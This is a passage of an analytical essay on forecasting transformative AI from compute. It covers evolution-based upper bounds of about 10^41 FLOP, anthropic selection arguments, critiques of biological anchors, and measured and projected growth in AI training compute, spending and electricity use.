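The 50% forecast for the coming decade uses an upper bound of 10^41 FLOP, an estimate of the computation involved in the evolution of human intelligence. In the slides for a talk, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Carl Shulman explains that evolution might provide such a bound because producing a feature that evolution can produce is at most as hard as it was for evolution. People have made some things that are hard for evolution, such as fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, because they can plan and use theory, whereas evolution tries random mutations of existing designs. If that advantage carries over to intelligence, engineers should need much less search than evolution did, though Shulman allows that the speedup may vary by problem.

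### What it would cost to repeat evolution

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replicate the evolution of intelligence. They first asked which parts of evolution an engineer could skip. Much of natural selection may have acted on the chemistry that powers cells, which engineers don't need to reinvent because computers run on electricity. On one view, everything that matters for AI lies in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

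Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals. An evolutionary algorithm makes variants of a program, tests them and keeps the best, and the tests usually take most of the computation. A test of intelligence would plausibly involve simulating a brain while it develops, learns and thinks, so the computation needed depends on the number of neurons. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. A fruit fly has 10^5 neurons, and most smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so assuming 10^5 for every insect gives a generous estimate of 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom added an order of magnitude for birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, or less than 10^18 neurons altogether.

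To run a billion years of this in one year, a computer must simulate 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed, which takes as much computation as 10^34 neurons at natural speed. The total also depends on the computation per neuron, which varies by ten orders of magnitude with the detail of the model. The table gives the products of the paper's figures. A year has about 10^7.5 seconds, so the total in FLOP is about 10^7.5 times the rate in FLOP/s.

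| How the simulation treats neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 10^41.5 to 10^42.5 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 10^44.5 |
| Electrically realistic (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 10^47.5 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 10^50.5 to 10^51.5 |

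Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, which converts to 10^38.5 to 10^51.5 FLOP. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end is three orders of magnitude below what their inputs imply. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one operation every 17 minutes, and the paper describes no model that uses so little computation. Unless they made a further reduction that they don't mention, the lower end should be about 10^34 FLOP/s, or 10^41.5 FLOP in total.

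The correction also affects Shulman and Bostrom's comparison with real computers. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. They wrote that even a century of this growth would not close the gap. But a century adds about 15 orders of magnitude, which would nearly close the gap to their published low end of 10^31. At the same rate, reaching 10^34 would take about 120 years, and 10^44 nearly 190.

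### Savings and missing costs

An engineer would not have to repeat evolution's inefficiencies. Besides the savings that Shulman mentioned to Patel, such as not repeating fatal mutations, the 2012 paper points out that natural selection often works against intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and in a deadly environment an animal may die before it benefits from what it learns. Much selection also acts on unrelated traits, as when immune systems and parasites keep evolving in response to each other. An engineer could set intelligence tests that gradually get harder, and intervene when the population gets stuck on a design that no small change improves. The tests could also be short, since judging an animal's competence may take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a lifetime.

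Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating the total saving and wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Starting from 10^41.5 FLOP, those savings would leave 10^36.5, 10^31.5 or 10^16.5 FLOP. The K computer could have performed 10^16.5 FLOP in three seconds, so a saving of 25 orders is hard to believe unless the starting figure is much higher. Even at the top of the range, a saving that large would leave 10^26.5 FLOP, less than developers have already used in the running example. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough to make artificial evolution a practical route to AI. The uncertainty about the saving matters less for an upper bound, because it only means that the bound is too high by an unknown amount.

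The computation that the estimate omits is a more serious problem for an upper bound. The neuron count leaves out bodies and surroundings. Evolution had these already, but an engineer would have to simulate them, and a simulation accurate down to the smallest particles would take far too much computation. Robots in the real world would not need a simulation, but they would have to live at natural speed, and repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom thought particle-level accuracy was unnecessary. AI programs already learn in abstract settings such as games and theorem proving, and an artificial environment that rewards reasoning would probably produce intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature.

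### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the total computation performed by nervous systems over evolution in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), and most forecasters now use her estimate. TAI is transformative AI, which she associates with world economic growth of about 30% a year instead of 3%. She dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She reasoned that the typical ancestor was tiny for most of that time, so she used the nematode, a small worm, to represent it. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at once, and at 10^4 FLOP/s each they perform 10^25 FLOP every second. Multiplying by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

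This is close to the corrected low end of 10^41.5, but partly by luck. That low end assumes 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Cotra elsewhere assumes 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain, which works out to about 10^4 FLOP/s for each of its roughly 10^11 neurons. At that rate, the 10^25 neurons in the older estimate would need 10^29 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. This is probably too high, because insect neurons have fewer connections than human ones, but it shows how far two reasonable calculations can differ. Ahuja and Schmidt, who spent about ten hours a week for two months rechecking the anchor in a 2023 mentorship programme, got an upper figure of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They complained that some inputs are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

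Nuño Sempere objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that the calculation covers nervous systems but omits the environment. The omission could be large for worms, because simulating their brains takes so little computation. If simulating a nematode's body and the soil around it took 10^9 FLOP/s, the environment would need 100,000 times as much computation as the brain, and the total would be 10^46 FLOP.

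Cotra thought engineers could easily improve on evolution, for example with smaller populations and less noisy tests, but she kept the figure at 10^41 partly to make up for costs she had left out, such as simulating the DNA of the simplest ancestors. The figure was one of six hypotheses about the computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and she gave it a weight of 10%. She did not treat it as a firm limit, and put another 10% on a requirement higher than any of the six predicted. She could see a case for raising this second weight to 25%, but not to 50% or more.

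She kept that figure low mainly because machine learning already seemed far more efficient than evolution. Developers trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, with about 10^23 FLOP. Animal brains together perform that much computation in less than a second of evolutionary history, so if training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. The comparison is good evidence about skills such as recognising objects and controlling movement, but weaker evidence about abilities that only humans have, since no program had them in 2020.

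### The lifetime anchor and the brain

The lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP depends on the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain. That figure comes from Joseph Carlsmith's Open Philanthropy report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, which compares four methods of estimating it. The mechanistic method adds up what neurons do. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. The forecaster multiplies the total, between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 crossings a second, by the FLOP needed to imitate one crossing. The functional method scales up from programs that do the job of some part of the brain, such as the retina. The limit method uses the brain's energy supply to cap its computation, and the communication method estimates that computation from the rate at which parts of the brain exchange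 information.

In the version of the report on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Carlsmith writes that existing computers cover the estimates of the brain's computing speed he finds most plausible, though matching the brain would also take other things, such as enough memory. His examples run from a $10,000 chip with 10^14 FLOP/s to a $1 billion supercomputer with 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Over thirty years, these two machines would perform about 10^23 and 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

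Cotra doubted that anyone could train a transformative model with as little as 10^24 FLOP. Programs learn from much more experience than people do: GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects, which a program would have to learn. Human-made products also tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She therefore raised the median for this hypothesis by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP, which she called a somewhat arbitrary choice. She gave the hypothesis a weight of only 5%, partly because rich companies could already have afforded training runs in much of its range and had not produced anything transformative.

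### Which figures can bound a search

Epoch AI's guide to the report notes that there is no single obvious way to interpret how much computation trained the human brain. The lifetime anchor covers one successful training run and leaves out the search for the brain's design, since a child starts with a design that evolution had already found. The evolution anchor includes that search, along with all the animals whose variations did not contribute to the design.

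The lifetime anchor is therefore at best a loose lower bound on the compute a search requires. The total includes the final run, so if that run needed at least 10^24 FLOP, the search would too, and probably much more. If the final run used 10^24 FLOP and accounted for 1% of the total, the search would take 10^26 FLOP. But a program might not need as much computation as a growing brain, and a forecaster who thinks software could learn more efficiently should set the bound lower. The exact bound hardly matters in the running example, because the search has already used 10^27 FLOP.

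Evolution's total computation is the right kind of quantity for an upper bound because it covers a search from start to finish, but it covers only one search. A team that repeated evolution might have to restart several times because its simulated world rewarded the wrong behaviour, and ten attempts at 10^41 FLOP each would take 10^42 FLOP. The bigger uncertainty is whether even a correctly set up attempt would succeed.

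### Why Earth may be a lucky case

People will find that evolution produced intelligent life on their planet whether this happens on one life-bearing planet in ten or one in 10^1000. The existence of human intelligence is therefore not evidence that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. Shulman contrasts this with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so its existence is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve.

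The upper bound depends on how rarely evolution produces intelligence. If it does so on one planet in a thousand, repeating it reliably means simulating about a thousand planets, which raises the bound from 10^41 to 10^44 FLOP. If it does so on only one planet in 10^1000, the bound is too high to be useful.

Whether human existence is evidence against such rarity depends on a disputed question in probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each in a numbered room. Someone wakes up in room 7. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers in some reference class, here everyone the coin toss created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so the person in room 7 should be 99% confident of heads. The self-indication assumption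 adds that existing at all is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Before looking at the room number, the person should therefore think tails 100 times as likely as heads. The number then favours heads by the same factor, so the final probability of heads is 50%.

Suppose a forecaster initially gives equal probability to intelligence evolving on one life-bearing planet in ten and on one in a million. Repeating evolution would take 10^42 FLOP in the first case and 10^47 in the second. Under self-sampling, with civilisations as the reference class, the odds remain even, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet whichever hypothesis is true. Under self-indication, the odds of the one-in-ten hypothesis are multiplied by 100,000, because there would be 100,000 times as many observers if it were true. Its probability rises to 99.999%, making the chance that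 10^47 FLOP is needed negligible.

Self-indication still does not establish a bound of exactly 10^41. If intelligence were very easy to evolve, it would usually appear earlier in a planet's history than it did on Earth, and aliens might have arrived before humans existed. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under self-indication, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. The rule also has consequences that many people reject. Anyone who assigns any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain that they live in it.

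A forecaster who prefers self-sampling needs evidence that luck in human ancestry cannot explain, such as the fact that considerable intelligence evolved several times. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants, whose lines split from the human one about 300 million and 100 million years ago respectively, are also very clever. Since human observers would exist with or without clever octopuses, these cases are evidence that the path from a simple nervous system to that level of intelligence is not extremely hard.

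The biological evidence leaves two gaps. First, nervous systems evolved only once, and the shared ancestor may have had a rare feature that later made larger brains possible, just as the eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all depend on proteins their common ancestor already had. Second, there is no other example of human-level intelligence. That could mean the last stage is hard, or only that the first species to get there prevents others from following. Humans have occupied the niche and driven many competitors extinct.

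The timing of human evolution also suggests that most planets like Earth never produce intelligence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the typical time needed to evolve intelligence is probably much shorter or much longer than the time a planet stays habitable, because there is no reason for the two to be close. If it were much shorter, humans would probably have appeared earlier in Earth's history, which suggests that it is much longer.

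Carter's model does limit how many improbable steps evolution needed. Call a step hard if it would on average take longer than the planet's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps, one after another, within a time t is proportional to t^n. So among planets that complete all n in time, the share that have finished by a fraction f of the period is

f^n

Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so intelligence appeared about 80% of the way through its habitable period. With one hard step, 80% of the planets that ever produce intelligence would have done so by this point. With seven, the share is 0.8^7, or 21%, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated, and with twenty it is about 1%. There were therefore probably no more than about seven hard steps.

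But the formula contains only the number of steps, not their difficulty. Hanson compares evolution to a burglar who has an hour to pick several locks, and whom the public hears about only if he succeeds. When he does succeed, a lock expected to take a million years opens about as quickly as one expected to take ten hours. Intelligence could therefore still be astronomically rare with seven steps. The model is more useful for estimating when the hard steps occurred. They tend to be evenly spaced, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one has occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor. Shulman adds that early hard steps matter less for AI, because engineers don't need to reinvent multicellular life and can study nervous systems that have already evolved.

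Self-sampling leaves real doubt about whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough, mainly because of the origin of nervous systems and the final stage to human intelligence. A forecaster can represent this doubt by assigning more probability to compute requirements above that bound. Cotra did not derive her 10% figure from observer selection, and these arguments give a reason to consider her 25% figure.

### Whether biology constrains engineers

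Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection applies even if evolution would succeed again. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had estimated from the retina that a brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010 and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argues that the computing power needed for AI depends on how much people know about intelligence. Moravec could extrapolate hardware speed, but not how fast that knowledge would grow or how far it would reduce the computation required.

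Yudkowsky is also confident that a sufficiently knowledgeable designer could build a mind that needs fewer operations per second than a brain. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must do many things in parallel that a chip could do more efficiently in sequence. Neurons are also noisy, which makes exact calculation inefficient, and they use about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for their computation. On this view, the lifetime anchor is not a lower bound. Yudkowsky also considers evolution's total a poor estimate of the computation AI will need. He says evolution used an absurd amount of computation, and that its main advantage was that it could produce a mind without anyone knowing how to design one.

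Holden Karnofsky, whose defence of Cotra prompted the comments on spreading belief below the upper bound, replied that she did not assume AI would come from the methods whose costs she estimated. He argued that once people can afford one workable method, they will probably have built AI by that method or a cheaper one, so her figures set a soft limit on how long it will take. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he finds the approach useful even though he agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard.

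Yudkowsky replies that the computing power a method needs can set an upper bound only if the method works. He suspected that the language models of the time, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for human level, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. This objection applies less to evolution than to any untested training method, because evolution has produced human intelligence at least once. The doubts about luck and uncounted computation still apply to evolution. Yudkowsky's remarks on the inefficiency of brains are consistent with an upper bound, since they imply that engineers will need less computing power than biology did. But they support the critic in those comments, who doubted that the computation evolution used is evidence of how much other methods need.

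Forecasters can also look for an upper bound outside biology. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, criticise biological anchors for usually forecasting only human-level AI, without intermediate milestones that would allow an early check of the method. They start from language models, whose prediction errors shrink in a regular way as training computation grows, and calculate how much computation a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its long texts from a human's. Such a model should be at least as competent as the humans it imitates, and a less faithful imitation might be enough, so the result is a soft upper bound. It does not depend on whether Earth was lucky to evolve intelligence, but it requires the trend in prediction errors to continue over many more orders of magnitude of computation than anyone has observed.

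## Records of how fast computing for AI grows

In the running example, cumulative compute grows fivefold every year for a decade, a total of seven orders of magnitude. That rate has been measured, but only for the largest training runs since 2020. Most other records of AI computing show slower growth, and limits on money and electricity make it doubtful that any of the fast rates will last ten years.

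Growth in orders of magnitude per decade is ten times the base-ten logarithm of the yearly multiple. Growth of 2.5x a year, for example, is 4.0 orders of magnitude per decade.

### Training runs since the 1950s

The figures that Shulman gave Patel imply that the computation used for record AI systems grew much faster after 2010 than before. If it grew by 24 orders of magnitude between 1952 and 2023, and 12.5 of those came before 2010, it grew by 2.2 orders per decade before 2010 and 8.8 per decade afterwards. If the total was 20 orders, divided between the two periods in the same proportion, the rates were about 1.8 and 7.3.

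OpenAI measured even faster growth in the years after 2012, in a series that AI Impacts reproduces but has not checked. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time and had enough public detail for an estimate. The computation doubled every 3.4 months, which is 11x a year or 10.5 orders of magnitude per decade. This pace did not last, and the total rise of 300,000-fold represents only about five years of growth at that rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates from the top five models that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, or 6.0 to 7.8 orders of magnitude per decade. Growth of 5x a year multiplies compute by about 10,000 over that period, whereas OpenAI's earlier rate would have multiplied it by over a million.

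The evidence for the last two years is thin. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, from the summer of 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With fivefold annual growth, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either growth had slowed or developers had done larger runs without publishing enough for outsiders to estimate them. Epoch says it has limited data on closed models after early 2025.

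The record also includes one known decrease in training compute. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch expected growth to resume because OpenAI's supply of computing was rising relative to the size of its training runs. GPT-6 Astra has since reached the top of Epoch's capability index, but a test score does not measure training compute.

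### Supercomputers, data centres and chips

Buildings and chip sales are harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI measures both in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimates on company accounts, analysts and press reports, and most have a 90% interval spanning a factor of about two. The data start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Because companies were added over time, early growth probably looks a little faster than it was.

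| Series | Period | Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record training runs | 1952–2010 | 1.5x to 1.6x | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| Record training runs, OpenAI's selection | about five years from 2012 | 11x | 10.5 |
| Training runs of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5x | 7.0 |
| Computing power available to OpenAI | 2023–2025 | 4.1x | 6.1 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | since 2022 | 3.3x | 5.2 |
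| Largest single data centre | since August 2024 | 3.3x | 5.2 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | up to Epoch's study | 2.5x | 4.0 |
| Capacity of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x | 4.0 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49x | 1.7 |

The supercomputer figure comes from an Epoch study that the newsletter Superintelligence summarised in *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*. The number of chips in leading systems grew 1.6x a year, and faster chips accounted for the rest of the performance growth. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch's data, gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x a year for growth in total chip capacity.

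Chip sales are the best guide to the near future. Chips sold add to the chips in operation, which add to cumulative compute, so a slowdown in sales takes some years to affect the total. Sales measured in computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown 2.5x a year since, according to Epoch AI, which sees signs of a further slowdown but none that is statistically significant. The 3.3x growth in total capacity therefore includes a surge that has passed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew only 2.6x over a recent year, but it also reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

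Construction plans suggest slower growth too. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Epoch AI expects the largest site in January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million. If no bigger site opens first, the record will be doubling about every eleven months over that period, compared with every seven months since August 2024. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so any bigger site due to open by January 2028 should already be under construction.

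### Three measures of search compute

Davidson tracked the compute used in the largest training run, assuming it is a constant share of all search compute. The alternatives are to track all the compute one laboratory uses for research or all the compute the whole field uses. Both are closer to the definition of search compute, but outsiders have to infer them from chips or spending.

Epoch AI compared press reports of OpenAI's total spending on computing in 2024 with the cost of training the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, including only about $500 million on final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

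In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) extended the comparison to two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, that had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the stock exchange. They estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars using assumed rental prices and rates of chip use. Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure includes an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and without that family it falls to about 12%.

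These are shares of spending. A final run's share of FLOP is higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often. If experiments get half as many operations per dollar, a final run that takes 10% of the spending does 18% of the computation. Davidson's shortcut also requires the share to be constant, which can't be checked with estimates that cover only one period for each of three companies.

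Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed only its electrical capacity, which Epoch converted using the mix of chips that Nvidia sold each year. OpenAI had about 0.9 million on average over 2025 and used about half for research and training. An H100 performs up to 10^15 FLOP/s, so if the chips averaged 20% of that speed, research and training used roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2025.

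Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had working AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. These chips would have performed about 6 × 10^28 FLOP during 2025.

| Measure | Computation in 2025 | Recent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5x |
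| OpenAI's research and training | about 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 4x or somewhat less |
| All AI chips, for any purpose | about 6 × 10^28 FLOP | about 3x |

The second growth rate is uncertain because OpenAI's whole fleet quadrupled in 2025 while the share going to research fell. The last row overstates search compute because it includes the computing used to run chatbots and choose advertisements. The five best-equipped American developers had 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the total. If each developer used half of its computing for research, as OpenAI did, their search compute was about a fifth of the field's computation, or 10^28 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic, from press reports, imply a slightly higher research share, 60% by cost.

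The field's cumulative search compute was therefore probably above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2025 and, at recent growth rates, about 10^28.5 by late 2026. The running example starts at 10^27, which is about right for the largest run. Starting at the field's total of 10^28.5 instead shortens the remaining range below 10^41 from 14 orders of magnitude to 12.5.

The choice of which compute to track matters more for estimating growth. A training run cannot use more computing power than its developer has, which is at most the whole field's. In 2025 the largest known run used about 0.8% of the computation performed by all AI chips. If runs keep growing 5x a year while the field grows 2.5x, one run will need every AI chip in the world after about seven years. Long before then, the largest run will stop being a constant share of search compute, so a forecaster who tracks it will overstate how quickly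 the search is growing.

The supply of chips also limits how fast individual AI laboratories can grow. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch calculates that if two companies with a fifth of the world's computing power quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

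### Spending, cheaper hardware and longer runs

The computing used in the largest training runs grows because developers run chips for longer, spend more on computing at any one time, and buy cheaper hardware. According to Epoch's trends page, the cost of training grows 3.5x a year. Some of that pays for running the same chips for longer, as Epoch AI found that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4x a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5x a year for spending on more computing at any one time. Cheaper hardware must then account for the remaining factor of 1.43 in the total growth of about 5x a year, which is close to the measured 1.49x improvement in performance per dollar.

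| Source of growth | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude per decade |
|---|---|---|
| More spending at any one time | 2.5x | 4.0 |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | 1.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.43x | 1.6 |
| Together | 5x | 7.0 |

Longer training runs will be the first source of growth in training compute to end. Instead of planning a run of more than about nine months, a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but that would require more spending. Longer runs also don't increase the total compute used in the search for human-level AI, because a laboratory that finishes one run early can use the same chips for the next.

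Cheaper hardware is the part of this growth most likely to continue. Performance per dollar has recently risen by 1.7 orders of magnitude per decade, close to the 1.5 that ordinary computers gained for decades. But the recent rate was measured over a short period, in which performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch elsewhere uses a historical improvement of about 30% a year, or 1.1 orders of magnitude per decade.

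That leaves spending, which accounts for more than half of the growth and has the clearest ceiling.

### Money, electricity and supply

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make nearly $700 billion in capital investments that year, some of it for maintenance and future capacity. Epoch estimates that all AI investment is close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The cloud companies' investment has been growing about 70% a year. If total AI investment grew at that rate while the world economy grew 3% a year, it would exceed 10% of world output by about 2031.

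According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would need to borrow to keep increasing investment at the same pace.

Lenders have so far been willing to finance computing for AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the programme. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Broadcom and its partners intend the deal to be the first of many, with more than 20 gigawatts of computing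 by 2028. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in AI computing. The loan terms support this for the next year or two, but they are weaker evidence about 2030 because the lenders were relying on suppliers whose own business depends on the AI boom.

The laboratories plan to keep expanding their computing capacity through 2027. OpenAI intended to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and forecast that its capacity would rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing 4x a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

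On its trends page, Epoch says growth looks set to continue through 2030. But in its article on laboratories, it argues that once they have absorbed the spare chips, fourfold annual growth would require investment to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more computing.

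A forecaster should be careful about including such a boom, because the formula depends on how much more search people will do if they have not yet found human-level AI. Doubling investment in computing every year from $1 trillion may require AI close to human level, so a forecast that assumes this growth partly assumes the result. Weaker AI could still raise growth somewhat, which is a reason to allow for a faster path but not to treat it as the normal case.

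Electricity is a more definite limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's power draw at tens of gigawatts worldwide. OpenAI's fleet had about 0.9 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025, about 78% more than two years earlier, so efficiency improved by about a third a year. At that ratio, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would draw 22 gigawatts. If that total grows 2.6x in a year and efficiency keeps improving, the draw in late 2026 would be about 40 gigawatts.

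If efficiency keeps improving by a third a year, each gigawatt will support about 17 times as much computing in ten years. A fleet a thousand times as powerful as today's would then need about 2,300 gigawatts, roughly two-thirds of the world's current average electricity generation. Growth of 2.5x a year for a decade would make the fleet about 10,000 times as powerful, and it would then need more than six times current world generation. Even the slower of the recent growth rates therefore cannot last ten years unless efficiency improves much faster or the world builds power stations faster than ever before.

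Chips and memory are already scarce. Epoch reports that the price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. In May 2026, it estimated that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, made up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. These shortages make a return to the sixfold growth of 2023 unlikely. But shortages like these usually delay growth rather than end it, because high prices encourage manufacturers to build factories.

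### Low, middle and high paths

The table gives three paths from late 2026. The last column for each decade shows the growth of the running total, calculated as in the earlier plateau examples. The low and middle paths describe the whole field's search compute and assume past growth of 4x a year. The high path describes the largest training run and assumes past growth of 5x a year. The largest run can grow faster for a time because it starts from a small share.

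| Path | Yearly growth, 2026–2036 | Orders covered | Yearly growth, 2036–2046 | Orders covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.5x for one year, then 1.3x | 2.1 | 1.15x | 0.9 |
| Middle | 3x for two years, 2x for two years, then 1.4x | 3.0 | 1.3x | 1.3 |
| High | 5x for four years, then 1.6x | 4.5 | 1.5x | 1.8 |

On the low path, developers install the chips they have ordered for 2027, and then investors lose confidence. Spending falls to the level needed to replace old chips, so computing power grows only because new chips improve by about 30% a year. In the second decade, that yearly improvement halves. A deliberate halt to large training runs, or a deeper financial collapse, would mean even less growth.

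The middle path assumes that laboratories carry out their plans for 2027 and 2028, then approach the limits on investment. After 2030, spending grows little faster than the economy, and better chips provide most of the growth in compute. Yearly search compute rises 270-fold by 2036. If research doubles its share of AI chips, the computing power of the whole fleet needs to grow about 135-fold, which takes about 310 gigawatts, or about 9% of present world generation. A decade of construction could plausibly supply that much electricity, though it is a lot for one industry.

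The high path assumes that the fivefold trend continues until 2030. Starting from 10^27 FLOP, the largest run would then use about 6 × 10^29. To finish in nine months with chips at 30% of peak speed, a developer would need about 90 million H100-equivalents, more than four times all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. On present trends, these 90 million would draw about 24 gigawatts and cost $250 billion to $300 billion to rent. Epoch AI's 2023 projection model included a cap on spending for one run, with an 80% range of 0.014% to 1.5% of world output and a median of about $165 billion. The rental cost on the high path is above that median but well within the range.

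None of the three paths reaches the seven orders of magnitude in the running example. Seven orders of magnitude above the starting point of 10^27 FLOP is 10^34 FLOP, more than 200 times what all the world's AI chips together would perform in 2036 on the middle path.

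## Evidence on whether more computing finds better algorithms

The low, middle and high paths cover between 2 and 4.5 orders of magnitude of computing in the next decade. The formula that turns them into a probability assumes that computing power is what limits the search. Under that assumption, a tenfold increase in cumulative compute covers the same share of the remaining range whether it takes one year or ten. If researchers mainly lack something else, such as good ideas, more computing power will bring human-level AI closer by less than the formula implies.

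### Ideas and experiments that take time

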